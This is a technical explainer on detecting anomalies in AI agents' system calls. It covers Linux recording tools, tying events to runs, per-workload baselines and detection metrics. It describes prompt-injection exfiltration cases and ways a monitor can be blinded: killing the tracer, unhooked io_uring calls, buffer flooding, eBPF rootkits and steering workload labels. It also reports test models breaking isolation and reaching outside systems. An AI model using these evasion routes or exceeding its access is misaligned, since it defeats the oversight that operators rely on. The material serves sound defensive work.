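# Detecting anomalies in a software agent's system calls, workload by workload

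## What a system-call monitor sees, and what "normal" means

System-call anomaly detection is a way to find intrusions on a computer. A monitor records the requests that programs make to the operating system, learns from attack-free activity what those requests usually look like, and raises an alarm when later activity departs from that pattern. The idea dates back to work on Unix programs in 1996. Most recently, it has been applied to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that choose and carry out their own sequences of actions on a computer. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands, are a familiar example.

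A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel to do something it cannot do by itself, such as read a disk, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks permissions. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programs mostly make these calls through wrapper functions in a standard library, so a programmer who opens a file may never see the call itself. A monitor at the kernel observes the call regardless of the wrapper or the language the tool was written in.

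### One small task, call by call

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a colleague described in `bug.md`. The agent reads the report, edits `parser.py`, runs the tests, finds that they need a missing package and fetches it. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, including every process it starts.

To read the report, the agent calls `openat` with the file's name and the kind of access it wants. If the permissions allow it, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file, and the agent passes that number to `read` to get the bytes. The agent's language model often runs on a provider's servers, so the agent then calls `connect` to open a connection and makes further calls to send the report and receive an answer. To edit `parser.py`, the agent either opens it for writing and issues `write` calls, or writes a temporary file and renames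 it over the old one.

Running the tests starts new processes. A `clone` call creates one, `execve` loads a program into it (first a shell, then Python), and Python opens a long series of library files before the first test starts. The package installer starts the same way, then looks up the address of the package index, connects, downloads an archive and unpacks it into dozens of new files.

| Step | File activity | Process activity | Network activity |
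|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | `openat` and `read` on `bug.md` | none | `connect`, `sendto`, `recvfrom` with the model provider |
| Edit the file | `openat` and `write` on `parser.py`, perhaps `rename` | none, if the agent's own process makes the edit | model provider |
| Run the tests | many `openat` and `read` calls on libraries | `clone`, `execve` of a shell and Python, `exit_group` at the end | model provider, plus whatever the tests contact |
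| Fetch the package | `openat` and `write` for each unpacked file, `unlink` for temporary ones | `clone`, `execve` of the installer | name server, package index, model provider |

The table's categories overlap a little, because `read` and `write` serve network connections as well as files. A monitor therefore has to track what each descriptor refers to.

Even small tasks produce many system calls. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran a Claude-based agent through 4,047 sessions and recorded 15 kinds of call, averaging about 3,500 events a session. Their median harmless session contained 7 `execve` calls, 29 `connect` calls and 633 `openat` calls. The median attack session also had 7 `execve` calls, a sign of how much attacks and ordinary work overlap.

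### What the record holds and what it lacks

A monitor can tell from a single recorded call which process acted, on what object, when, and with what outcome. In a sample trace that King and colleagues print, a process opens a file of cloud credentials, reads 412 bytes from it, connects to an outside address and sends 512 bytes, all within about five milliseconds. Each line gives a timestamp, the call, its arguments and the kernel's return value, which lets an analyst distinguish a successful theft from a refused attempt. Records of process creation add ancestry, so the analyst can trace a download program back through the shell that launched it to the agent.

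A system-call monitor usually can't read the user's request or the agent's reasons, because both travel between the agent and its model as encrypted bytes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions the "semantic gap". In its example, the instruction "find and fix the bug in the authentication module" leads to file reads, a compiler launch and a Python launch. These calls don't show whether the agent did what it was told. Fixing a bug in `parser.py` and adding a backdoor to it both appear as `write` calls on the same file, possibly of similar length.

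The recorder that King and colleagues used kept up to 256 bytes of each text argument, enough for most file names and the opening of a file's contents, but interpreting those bytes is a separate problem. Some attacks also leave no signature in either the system calls or the agent's transcript. The same team lists a tool that returns false content, a signal hidden in the timing between calls, and a message hidden in blank space.

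The agent's own log has the opposite weakness, since an entry may record that the agent ran a build script but omit everything the script did. In an announcement carried by Help Net Security (*Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*), the security vendor Sysdig reports about seven processes in the kernel for every action in the agent's log. This early figure comes from the vendor's own product, so it is safest to treat it as a rough indication of scale.

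A detector seldom receives the whole record anyway. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, use the term observation model for exactly the information about an action that a detector gets. Write π(x) for the input that a given detector receives about operation x. If an attacker's operation a and a legitimate operation b satisfy

π(a) = π(b),

then the detector must give both the same score, however good its learning method. Take a detector that receives only the names of calls. The sequence `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `sendto` fits the credential theft above, and it equally fits an installer that reads its settings file and contacts the package index. Add file paths and network addresses to the observation model and the two come apart. The limit therefore belongs to a particular detector's input, and Chen and colleagues are careful to say that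 it does not cover everything an operating system could record.

### The threat

In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, the attacker places instructions where the agent will read them, in a document, a web page, a message or the output of a tool. The attacker needs no account on the machine. The agent treats the instructions as part of its job and from then on acts for the attacker, using its own account and permissions. This is an example of what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

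Zheng and colleagues staged such a case by telling an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt presented an extra command as a necessary build step, and the agent read `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on the machine, and sent it to a collection server. Permission checks didn't prevent this because any program on a standard Linux system may read `/etc/passwd`. Many harmless programs do so to look up user names.

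Besides misleading text, King and colleagues model two other threats. An attacker may tamper with a third-party tool package so that the tool does something extra alongside its advertised job, or a user may hide a harmful request in a prompt under an innocent cover task. An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test in July broke through their isolation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has also disclosed unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

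At the kernel level, all of these cases involve the expected process making the wrong calls. The monitor has to be out of the agent's reach, because detection is of little use if the agent can edit the record it relies on. Chen and colleagues assume a trustworthy kernel and run the monitoring under a separate account that the agent cannot write to.

### Permissions, rules and anomalies

Access control is the older defence and, where it applies, the better one. It refuses a forbidden call before the call takes effect. It works well when the agent never needs what the policy forbids, such as another user's files, but badly when the agent's job requires the same access. Chen and colleagues tested several Linux protections against six ways of altering or removing the file that held an agent's long-term memory. Marking the file read-only stopped direct writes, but the agent could still delete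 it or rename another file over it. Three stricter mechanisms stopped all six operations, but they also blocked a memory update that the operator had approved.

Signature rules let the call proceed but raise an alarm if it matches a pattern that somebody wrote in advance, such as "a web server has started a shell". They are easy to read, and the matching rule shows why the alarm was raised, but they reflect their writers' assumptions about what the machine is for. King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source rule engine, to their agent sessions and scored each session by the number of distinct rules that fired. The area under the curve was 0.565. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack session scores higher than a randomly chosen session from the comparison group, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing. The default rules suit servers,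 where starting a shell is suspicious, whereas a coding agent does so routinely. Rules written for agents might well do better, but people would still have to think of each pattern in advance.

Anomaly detection does not require a list of attacks. It learns from clean runs, meaning runs that contain no attack, and flags departures from them, so it may catch an attack that nobody has described yet. However, an alarm means only that something is unusual. A new compiler version can raise an alarm even though it is harmless, and a theft goes undetected if it uses only the usual calls.

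A trained classifier may use the same record, but it learns from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs. Most of the detectors that King and colleagues compare are trained classifiers, so their results mainly show whether system calls contain a useful signal. They are weaker evidence about a detector trained without attack examples.

### Normal for one kind of work

"Normal" means whatever pattern appears in a particular collection of clean runs, as seen through a particular observation model. The baseline is the learned description of that pattern. A pooled baseline comes from all clean runs together, while a per-workload baseline comes from the clean runs of one workload. A workload is a kind of work, such as coding or system operations, whose runs should resemble one another.

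Outgoing connections are a good example of why it helps to separate runs by workload. Suppose that, excluding traffic to the model provider, 98 of 100 clean runs that install packages contact an outside address, but only 2 of 100 clean runs that summarise a local document do. Across all 200 runs, half make an outside connection, so seeing one is almost no help in detecting an anomaly. Among the summarising runs, only 2 percent make a connection, so one is worth investigating. Among the installation runs, a run without a connection is unusual, most likely because the package was already in the local cache.

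Real agents' normal behavior differs by workload. Chen and colleagues counted how many distinct self-state files, which hold an agent's own memory, instructions and configuration, changed in each clean run. Across 60 coding runs the mean was 0.15, and no run changed more than one. Across 66 operations runs, which included work on the agent's own configuration, the mean was 2.09 and the median 2. A run that changes two such files is therefore typical for operations but above anything observed in the coding runs.

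Each per-workload baseline rests on fewer runs than the pooled one, so it is more likely to lack a harmless variation and raise a false alarm when that variation occurs. The monitor also has to know which workload a new run belongs to. Separate baselines help little when a workload's normal behavior is already broad. During a package installation, for example, a connection that carries stolen data out is hard to distinguish from the many others unless the detector also receives the destination. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the benefit of separate baselines as a hypothesis to test.

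### Error rates and coverage

Judging a detector requires three figures, which we can define using an example of ten runs. Suppose five runs contain an attack, five are clean, and the detector examines the sizes of file writes.

| Runs | What happened | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | attack | alarm |
| 4 | attack | no alarm |
| 5 | attack that deletes a file and writes nothing | no decision possible |
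| 6, 7, 8, 9 | clean | no alarm |
| 10 | clean | alarm |

The true-positive rate is the share of attack runs that the detector flags, here 3 of 5, or 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that it flags, here 1 of 5, or 20 percent. Neither rate is informative alone, since a detector that flags every run reaches 100 percent on both. Coverage is the share of attack runs on which the detector can make a decision, here 4 of 5, because run 5 contains no write to measure.

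The first figure, the true-positive rate, depends on which attacks are counted. Researchers often count only the attacks that a method can handle, which would turn 3 of 5 (60 percent) into 3 of 4 (75 percent). The gap can be much larger in practice. One detector that Chen and colleagues tested, a pooled baseline of write sizes and timings, flagged 19 of the 23 attack runs on which it could decide, or 83 percent, but that was only 35 percent of all 55 attack runs. They therefore report coverage, the share of attack runs on which a detector can decide, beside the rate. Without it, readers can't tell how many attacks the rate leaves out.

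## Recording what the agent does and tying each event to a run

Error rates and coverage mean little if the recorder missed part of a run or mixed its calls with another run's. A Linux monitor assembles its record from one or more mechanisms built for watching files, auditing and debugging, because Linux has no recorder made for this job.

### The recording mechanisms

The simplest recording method is inotify. A program gives the kernel a list of files and directories, and the kernel returns an event when one of them is changed, moved or deleted. The overhead is low because nothing off the list produces an event. However, inotify events don't include a process ID. If `parser.py` changes while an agent and a backup program are both running, the event doesn't show which program changed it. Each subdirectory also needs its own watch, so inotify can miss files that a program writes to a new directory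 before the watch is in place.

With fanotify, a monitor can cover a whole mounted filesystem in one request, and each event includes the ID of the process responsible. The monitor can also delay the opening of a file until it approves the request. Monitoring this way requires administrator privileges, and fanotify reports only file events, not network connections. Like inotify, it also misses edits made through memory mapping, in which a program treats a file as part of its own memory and changes it without calling `write`.

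The auditd program collects records from the Linux audit framework, which is used mainly for compliance and forensic work. An administrator writes rules that name the system calls to record. For each match, the kernel records the call, its result, the account behind it and the paths involved, but not the data that the program reads or writes. One call can produce several records with the same serial number, which the monitor must use to group them. Broad rules on a busy machine produce so many records that administrators often narrow the rules and lose detail.

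eBPF allows a privileged user to load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to points that system calls pass through. The kernel checks each program first and refuses it if, for example, it might loop forever. One mechanism then covers processes, files and network connections, and the program can discard unwanted events before they leave the kernel. Fournier, in *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, describes five years of running eBPF in a security product at the monitoring company Datadog. He rates its cost as generally lower than that of the audit framework or of `ptrace`, the debugging interface behind strace, but his list of gaps is long. Some attachment points never fire for 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel. Programs can also submit file operations through `io_uring`, a queue that they share with the kernel, and a monitor that watches only the ordinary calls then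 has no `openat` to record. New kernels add new calls as well, such as `openat2` in Linux 5.6, and each needs its own hook.

Sysdig capture stores system calls, their arguments and their results in a file. Its library, libsinsp, identifies the file or connection that each descriptor referred to. An analyst can replay the capture later, for example to test a new detector on old runs. Capture files are large. Sysdig receives the events through a kernel driver or an eBPF program, so it can lose some under load.

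The strace tool instead uses `ptrace`, which has the kernel stop the process on entry to a call and again on return while strace copies out the arguments and the result. Because the process waits, events don't overflow a buffer, but the waiting also makes strace slow. Unless the user turns on a filtering option, the process stops even for calls that strace then leaves out of its log. A process can have only one tracer, so a coding agent under strace can't attach a debugger to the program it is fixing, which may change how it approaches the task.

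No single source identifies the process, the file and the outcome in every case, so Chen and colleagues ran inotify, fanotify, auditd, eBPF and Sysdig capture side by side. King and colleagues used only strace.

### Which processes belong to the run

The monitor starts from the agent's first process and follows its descendants. When the agent runs the tests on `parser.py`, a `clone` call returns the number of a new process, say 431, and the monitor adds 431 to the run. Process 431 then calls `execve` to become a shell, and the shell clones process 432, which becomes Python. Because `execve` replaces the program but keeps the process number, the monitor must update the program's name and keep the ancestry.

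If the monitor misses an `execve` when a shell process switches to running Python, it keeps the old name and records Python's file reads under the shell. Linux also reuses process numbers, so if the monitor misses the exit of process 432 and an unrelated program later receives that number, it adds that program's calls to the agent's run. A key that combines the process number with the process's start time avoids this. Fournier describes a further safeguard in Datadog's monitor, which compares the identity of the program file on disk with the one in its own table. If they differ, the monitor rereads the process's details from `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists running processes.

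The monitor has to trace process ancestry from events as they happen. If a parent exits before its child, the kernel gives the child a new parent, often process 1. A monitor that reads `/proc` only afterwards finds no link to the agent.

### Which file a call reached

A `write` call contains a descriptor but no file name, so the monitor has to keep a table of each process's open descriptors. Here is how that table changes as process 432 edits a file and then opens a connection.

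| Call by process 432 | Descriptor 3 afterwards | Usable record |
|---|---|---|
| `openat("parser.py") = 3` | `/work/app/parser.py` | opens the file |
| `write(3, …, 180) = 180` | unchanged | writes 180 bytes to the file |
| `close(3) = 0` | free | closes the file |
| `socket(…) = 3` | a new socket | prepares a connection |
| `connect(3, 203.0.113.42:443) = 0` | that connection | contacts the address |
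| `write(3, …, 180) = 180` | unchanged | sends 180 bytes to the address |

The two `write` lines differ only in the bytes written. If the recorder loses the three calls between them, the monitor logs the outgoing data as a second edit to `parser.py`, and nothing in the record looks wrong. Descriptor tables also pass from parent to child, because a child process normally starts with a copy of its parent's descriptors and keeps most of them through `execve`.

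An unresolved path is easier to notice. It appears as a call such as `write(7, …, 512) = 512` with no earlier event showing what descriptor 7 refers to, perhaps because the file was already open when recording began. A detector that measures write sizes for each file then can't assign those 512 bytes to a file. If it ignores them, the run appears to have written less than it did.

File names are also unreliable. The name `parser.py` means different files in different working directories, and a symbolic link gives a file a second name. If a monitor reads the name from the program's memory, an attacker can use another thread to change it after the monitor reads it but before the kernel does. Fournier's team avoids these problems by building the full path from the kernel's file structures. However, a file with two hard links still has two valid paths, so a rule or baseline that includes only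 one is incomplete.

Later processing can't recover calls that were never recorded. King and colleagues recorded 15 calls: `execve`, `clone`, `clone3`, `exit_group`, `open`, `openat`, `read`, `write`, `unlink`, `unlinkat`, `connect`, `bind`, `sendto`, `recvfrom` and `ptrace`. Without `close` or the calls that duplicate descriptors, it isn't always possible to determine what a given `write` reached. This matters little for their numerical detectors, which count calls and distinct paths. The absence of `rename` and `chmod` is more serious. If an agent replaces its memory file by renaming another file over it, such a log contains the writes to the new file but not the replacement. Chen and colleagues needed both operations because their attacks included them.

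### Joining sources and counting what is lost

When several recorders are running, one edit to a memory file can produce four or five records, and counting each one separately would overstate the agent's activity. Chen and colleagues use software they call a normalizer to combine records from auditd, eBPF, fanotify and Sysdig into one stream, which gives each operation's process, ancestry, object and outcome. They kept inotify separate as an independent timeline of file changes and a check for overflow. They also saved the state of the clocks with each run, because joining records across sources depends on comparable times.

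Most recorders pass events to the monitor through a fixed-size buffer. If the monitor reads too slowly, the buffer fills and the recorder loses events. A well-built recorder numbers its events and counts those it fails to deliver. A jump from event 57 to event 60 shows that two events are missing, but not what they were. Without numbering, a lost event leaves only a gap in the record, such as a process that reads files but has no recorded start.

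Events can arrive out of order as well as go missing. If an `openat` arrives before the `execve` that preceded it, the monitor attributes the file access to the wrong program. Datadog's monitor holds events for a few milliseconds and sorts them, which Fournier says helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

A recorder is most likely to lose events when the loss does the most harm. The busiest 1 percent of attack sessions in King and colleagues' collection each made at least 235,186 `openat` calls, against 7,652 for the busiest 1 percent of harmless sessions. Those attacks would put the most strain on a recorder that depends on a buffer. An attacker can also create the strain deliberately. In Fournier's example, the attacker makes many `connect` calls that never return, and each takes a place in the monitor's table of unfinished calls until the table is full.

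A drop counter counts only dropped events that had reached the recorder. If an eBPF hook fails to fire, the event never enters the buffer, and in some cases the counter misses it too. The same is true of a file operation through `io_uring` if nobody hooked it. Checking for zero drops is therefore necessary, but a second source or a deliberate test is also needed to confirm that the recorder covers the operations that matter.

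### Rejecting faulty runs

Chen and colleagues used both kinds of check. They admitted a run only if every required source had produced data, the drop and overflow counters were at zero, the Sysdig file had ended properly, and the normalizer had matched at least 95 percent of file descriptors to paths. They also required that no write to the agent's self-state be left unresolved. The normalizer matched every descriptor in all 236 clean runs, so the results don't depend on where they set the threshold.

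The coverage test applied four operations (write, rename, delete and change permissions) to four kinds of file: the main memory file, a memory log, an instruction file and a configuration file. All 16 combinations appeared, as required, in the provenance graph, which links processes to files and connections with an edge for each recorded action. One of the nine descriptors in the test stayed unresolved, but it belonged to a socket of the audit system's own control tool. The test supports the claim that the recorders cover ordinary changes to these files, but it did not cover heavy load or edits through memory mapping.

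The team also took snapshots of the files before and after each run, recording a cryptographic hash of each file's contents. The snapshots can't show who changed a file or how many times, but they don't depend on the event stream. If a file's hash differs between the two snapshots and no recorder logged a matching event, the record is incomplete.

They kept invalid runs on file with the reason for the failure and never counted them as "no alarm". The same rule makes sense in deployment, where the operator usually can't repeat the run. A failed recording should count as no decision, which lowers coverage, and it should probably trigger its own alert because an attacker may have caused it. Discarding faulty runs from the training data can bias the baseline, because if the busiest runs fail most often, the baseline will come from unusually quiet ones.

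### One container and one tracer per run

Even a complete record is of little use if it mixes events from several runs. King and colleagues avoided this by running each session in a fresh Docker container, which has its own set of process numbers. Inside the container, one copy of strace launched the agent, followed every descendant and wrote to a log used only for that container. No process outside the container could descend from the traced one, so the monitor never had to sort events into runs by time, user or program name.

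To check the arrangement, the team ran ten trials with three containers at a time, for 30 runs. Each container ran a script that put a unique tag into its commands, file names and written data. The recorders logged 8,240 events from 450 processes, and no log contained another run's tag. Only 720 of those events (about 9 percent) carried a tag, so the tag search is direct evidence only for them. For the rest, the team relied on a second check that ran outside the containers. Twenty times a second, it read each process's control group, the kernel's label for a group of processes, which here was one per container. Every process's control group matched the container whose log had recorded the process.

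The result is convincing for this design, mostly because the design leaves little room for error. However, the scripts were synthetic, and three runs at once is a light load. The test also only checked for events recorded in the wrong log, so it wouldn't detect an event missing from every log.

King and colleagues leave three situations for later work: agents that run directly on a shared host, agents that were already running when the recorder started, and agents inside code editors or other desktop applications. On a developer's laptop, for instance, the agent and the developer may both run `git` in the same directory under the same account. Only their ancestry distinguishes the two processes in the data. Ancestry doesn't help when the agent asks a running service, such as the Docker daemon, to start a program. The agent's record then shows a short exchange with a local socket, while the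 program and everything it does appear under the service.

If a long-lived agent started before the recorder, the record lacks the agent's earlier events. It begins with reads and writes but doesn't show when the processes started or the descriptors were opened. The monitor can recover the current process tree and open files from `/proc`, but not what happened earlier. King and colleagues mention this remedy but didn't test it. If the same process serves one task after another, the monitor also needs another source for when each task begins and ends.

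Chen and colleagues avoided shared hosts differently, by running the agent under a dedicated account in a virtual machine and allowing only one recording per machine at a time. This is simple and reliable, but it requires a separate virtual machine for each simultaneous run.

The network setup in King and colleagues' laboratory affected the data they recorded. For safety, a local server intercepted all traffic leaving the container, so an attempt to steal data by sending it to a reserved, unreachable address still produced successful `connect` and `sendto` calls. On an ordinary network, the same attempt would have returned an error. Attributing each event to the correct run does not fix this, and a detector trained on these runs may partly learn the behavior of the laboratory's network.

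### What recording costs

Neither study measured how much its recorders slowed the agent. King and colleagues report a mean session length of 14.9 seconds, which works out at roughly 235 recorded calls a second. An agent also spends much of its time waiting for its model, so stopping at each call is probably tolerable in such sessions. It would be much less tolerable during a long compilation, where calls come far faster. The sessions King and colleagues recorded also had a default limit of 180 seconds, which a run slowed by strace could reach before the work is done.

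In 2025, Zheng and colleagues reported a measured overhead of less than 3 percent for AgentSight, their eBPF monitor for agents. That is encouraging for a single eBPF recorder, but we can't use it as the figure for five recorders running at once.

The usual way to save money is to discard events inside the kernel. Fournier reports that Datadog's default rules allow its monitor to drop up to 95 percent of captured events this way. A rule engine can do this safely because its rules determine which events could matter, but an anomaly detector has no such rules. Any event the filter removes is also missing from the observation model, both in training and in use, so the designer has to choose the detector's inputs before choosing the filter.

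### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

King and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves the recorder exposed to the agent. The tracer runs inside the agent's container, and its log is in the same filesystem. A malicious agent could use `ptrace` to interfere with the tracer. The attempt would appear in the log, but their detectors don't use that signal. If the agent has the tracer's permissions, it could also stop the tracer with `kill`, which is not among the 15 recorded calls, so the log would end without an explanation. This is acceptable for a research collection in which no attack targeted the recorder, but a deployed monitor needs to run outside the container.

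The separate monitoring account that Chen and colleagues used prevents the agent from tampering with the monitoring directly, but only until the agent gains administrator rights. An intruder with those rights can distort what the kernel reports. In 2021 Fournier's team demonstrated this with an attack tool, built entirely in eBPF, that could hide processes and send data out. Sending each record to another machine as soon as it is created limits the damage. An agent that later takes over the host can falsify new records, but it can't use that access to change the records already sent of the calls that led up to the takeover.

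## Dividing runs by workload and collecting clean ones

Once the monitor has tied each event to the right run, its designer must choose which earlier runs to compare that run with. With a per-workload baseline, the monitor gives each run a workload label w and computes a score s(x | w), which measures how far run x departs from the clean runs with the same label. Statisticians call this conditioning on w. Conditioning helps only if the label is informative and correct. An attacker who can change the label can also choose the baseline.

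### What the label can be

| Condition on | Who supplies the label | Can the agent influence it? | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable | the kernel, at each `execve` | yes, by choosing, copying or renaming programs | the monitor compares a process with a different program's baseline |
| Container image | the container platform, before the run | not for its own container | every run in that container gets the wrong baseline |
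| Agent software and version | the deployment record, or a hash of the installed files | only if it can update itself or edit its settings | a harmless update looks like an attack |
| Declared task type | a user, a scheduler, or a classifier that reads the request | yes, if the agent or the text it reads can affect the choice | an attack may get a permissive baseline |
| Phase of the task | the agent's log, or a guess from recent calls | yes, in most designs | an attack may fall in a period when edits are expected |
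| Learned group | a clustering algorithm | yes, through its behavior | the monitor compares the run with work it only happens to resemble |

The executable is the easiest label to get, but it describes a process rather than a run. It also doesn't show much about what an interpreter is doing. When the agent fixes `parser.py`, the same Python executable may run both the tests and the package installer, so the two would share a baseline. Hashing the executable identifies a renamed copy, but not which script Python is running.

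The container image's usefulness for separating workloads depends on how the operator builds images. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the operating-system resources that Claude Code used in 144 runs of software tasks. Each task had its own image from the benchmark, so a baseline for each image would have been built from about one task. If a company starts every agent from one standard image, the image can't be used to tell workloads apart.

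The software version label also has to identify the language model. In the same measurements, Claude Code ran with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.7-Flash. With Haiku, 17.3 percent of tool time went to sub-agents, while with GLM, 98.8 percent went to shell commands. A hash of the installed program would have grouped the runs from both models together. A provider can also change a hosted model without changing any file on the machine.

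*AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026), a post from the security vendor ARMO, recommends checking new behavior against a record of deployments, model updates and prompt revisions. The type of change matters as well as its date. If an agent starts using a new access role two hours after a prompt revision, the timing fits, but a prompt revision doesn't normally require new permissions.

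The declared task type comes closest to what the designer wants, but it is the easiest label to get wrong. It is most trustworthy when a user or scheduler sets it before the agent reads anything. If a language model classifies the request instead, hidden text in the request could steer the result. An attack that changes two self-state files stands out against the clean coding runs that Chen and colleagues recorded, but looks ordinary if the monitor files the run under operations. Filing a harmless operations run under coding causes a false alarm. Some requests also belong to two types, such as "fix this bug, and remember how I like my tests named". Chen and colleagues took each task from a collection of known type, so their experiment didn't include the labelling errors that a deployed monitor will make.

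Dividing runs by phase is appealing because agents often work in a recognizable order. In the AgentCgroup measurements, file reading was concentrated in the first 30 percent of a run, and shell commands peaked between 40 and 80 percent. A live monitor can't use those percentages directly, because the length of a run isn't known until it ends. It would have to infer the phase from the agent's own actions, which a compromised agent controls. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter use of phases, in which an agent may update its own memory and instructions only during an explicit update phase. A trusted component would have to open that phase, since otherwise an attacker could tell the agent to declare one itself.

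### Letting the data form the groups

A designer can also have an algorithm group the clean runs without using labels. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with records that agent software already keeps, including plans, tool calls, messages between agents and events such as retries. It turns each run into a graph with a node for each step and edges for order, delegation and data flow. Two neural networks, one using what each step was and the other using how the steps connect, then convert the graph into a list of numbers, z(x).

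Training uses only clean runs. For each one, the software makes a harmless variant, for example by reordering independent steps. It also makes variants that each break one regularity, such as by removing a hand-off between agents or extending a retry loop. The networks learn to place the harmless variant near the original and the broken ones far from it. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the 4,494 training runs into 150 groups, about 30 runs each on average. It does so by repeatedly assigning each run to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its runs. The score of a new run is its squared distance from the nearest centre,

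S(x) = minₖ ‖z(x) − mₖ‖²,

where mₖ is the centre of group k.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 centres with one, the share of anomalous runs that Skynet caught fell from 94.8 to 65.6 percent, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.71 percent. A single average describes these clean runs badly, partly because the team collected them from three very different settings: a household simulator, a science simulator and a mock shopping site.

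A larger concern is that the anomalous runs came from separate benchmark collections, so Skynet may partly be telling one benchmark from another. This suspicion fits its results on one collection, where it caught every example of all 17 failure types, including hallucinations. In the collection with the broadest mix of threats, it caught 74 percent of indirect prompt injections, attacks that place harmful instructions in something the agent reads.

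Without a label, a monitor scores a run by its distance to the nearest centre of any workload. That score can be lower than the run would get against the group where it belongs, but never higher. Suppose a poisoned README leads a coding agent to rewrite its own configuration, and the run as a whole now resembles operations work. The nearest centre is then an operations centre, so the score is low. Comparing the run only with coding groups would have given a higher score.

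Grouping whole runs is wasteful if each run combines a few familiar pieces. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the pieces instead. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments, and a gateway between the agent and its tools logs every call. TraceAegis assigns each tool a level based on the order of calls in clean runs. The tools that record and analyse symptoms come first. The orthopedics and psychiatry tools can follow in either order, so they share a level. TraceAegis then splits a run that calls both into two units, one from symptoms to orthopedics and the other from symptoms to psychiatry.

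Dividing runs into units, one per department, makes better use of limited data. An agent can visit three of 18 departments in 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 different sequences, but there are only 18 units to learn. A language model summarises when each unit is appropriate, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. A new run fails the check if it contains an unknown unit or a known unit appears under the wrong conditions.

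In the hospital test, removing the hierarchy lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.948 to 0.499 with one language model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another. But the hospital agent follows a narrow script, with fewer than five tool calls in an average clean run, and the team generated 1,300 clean runs for it. A coding agent reads, edits and tests in whatever order the bug requires, so most of its tools would probably end up on the same level, and the hierarchy would rule out very little.

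Both systems work above the system-call level, and neither team tested its method on kernel events. A system-call monitor could adapt these methods by clustering runs on their counts of files, processes and connections, or by treating each command the agent starts as a unit. It is an open question whether the groups would be as clear.

### How much workloads differ

Chen and colleagues chose four workloads for contrast. The coding runs solve Python exercises from a public benchmark, and the knowledge-work runs answer questions from supplied sources. The team wrote the tasks for the operations runs and for the general-assistance runs, which cover everyday work with files. The table extends the earlier counts of self-state files changed per clean run to all four workloads.

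| Workload | Clean runs | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | 60 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations | 66 | 2.09 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Knowledge-work and general-assistance runs changed a similar number of files on average, but the distributions differ. No knowledge-work run changed more than one file, so the mean of 0.83 implies that about 50 of the 60 runs changed exactly one. At least half of the general-assistance runs changed none, while others changed two or three. A run that changes two files would therefore be new for knowledge work but not for general assistance.

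The size of these gaps depends on the tasks. A task about the agent's own settings, for example, naturally changes settings files. Chen and colleagues present the workloads as contrasting examples, not as a sample of how people use agents, so a designer would need to measure the gaps again in each new environment.

### What splitting costs

The team had 176 clean runs for training: 45 for coding, 45 for knowledge work, 51 for operations and 35 for general assistance. Coding runs changed an average of 0.15 files each, so the 45 training runs contain about seven file changes. This is an estimate because the average covers all 60 coding runs, including those held back for testing. The same calculation gives about 37 changes for knowledge work, 107 for operations and 26 for general assistance. Pooling the four workloads gives about 177 changes, but 60 percent come from operations, so the pooled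 baseline mostly describes that workload.

The statistical baselines in this study keep a separate average for each combination of file and operation. If the seven changes fall into three or four combinations, each average is based on about two values, and a standard deviation from two values is nearly useless. A combination that never appeared in training gets an infinite score, so the first harmless edit to a new file always raises an alarm.

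Simple yes-or-no features suffer as well. If a harmless event occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it never appears in n independent training runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a harmless event occurs in 5 percent of runs, the chance that it appears in none of the collected runs is about 10 percent with 45 runs and about 1 in 8,000 with 176. A workload with 20 such events would, on average, have two missing from its own 45-run baseline. Pooling runs across workloads solves this only for events that the workloads share.

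Each additional label makes the groups smaller. Four workloads, two language models and three software versions would make 24 groups, with about seven of the 176 runs in each. Even so, splitting by workload slightly lowered false alarms in Chen and colleagues' test. One compromise is shrinkage, which pulls a small group's estimates toward the pooled ones. A simpler precaution is to split only where clean runs really differ and use the pooled baseline for any group that is still too small.

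### Rules for collecting clean runs

Training and test runs should come from different scenarios, where a scenario is one specific task, such as fixing the bug in `parser.py`. Two runs of the same task open many of the same files, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other would have a lower false-positive rate than it would on new work. Chen and colleagues trained on 81 scenarios and measured false alarms on 20 others, with three runs of each. They fixed the test set before scoring any detector and left out earlier comparisons that they considered leaky.

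Repeating a scenario is still worthwhile because the same agent can do the same task differently. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) gave each configuration three attempts at every task. Between 23.1 and 50.8 percent of tasks, depending on the configuration, received both a zero and a positive score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 repeats for each pairing of agent and model, and describes a single run as one draw from a distribution. Both studies measured result quality, not system calls, but the calls very likely vary too when one attempt succeeds and another fails.

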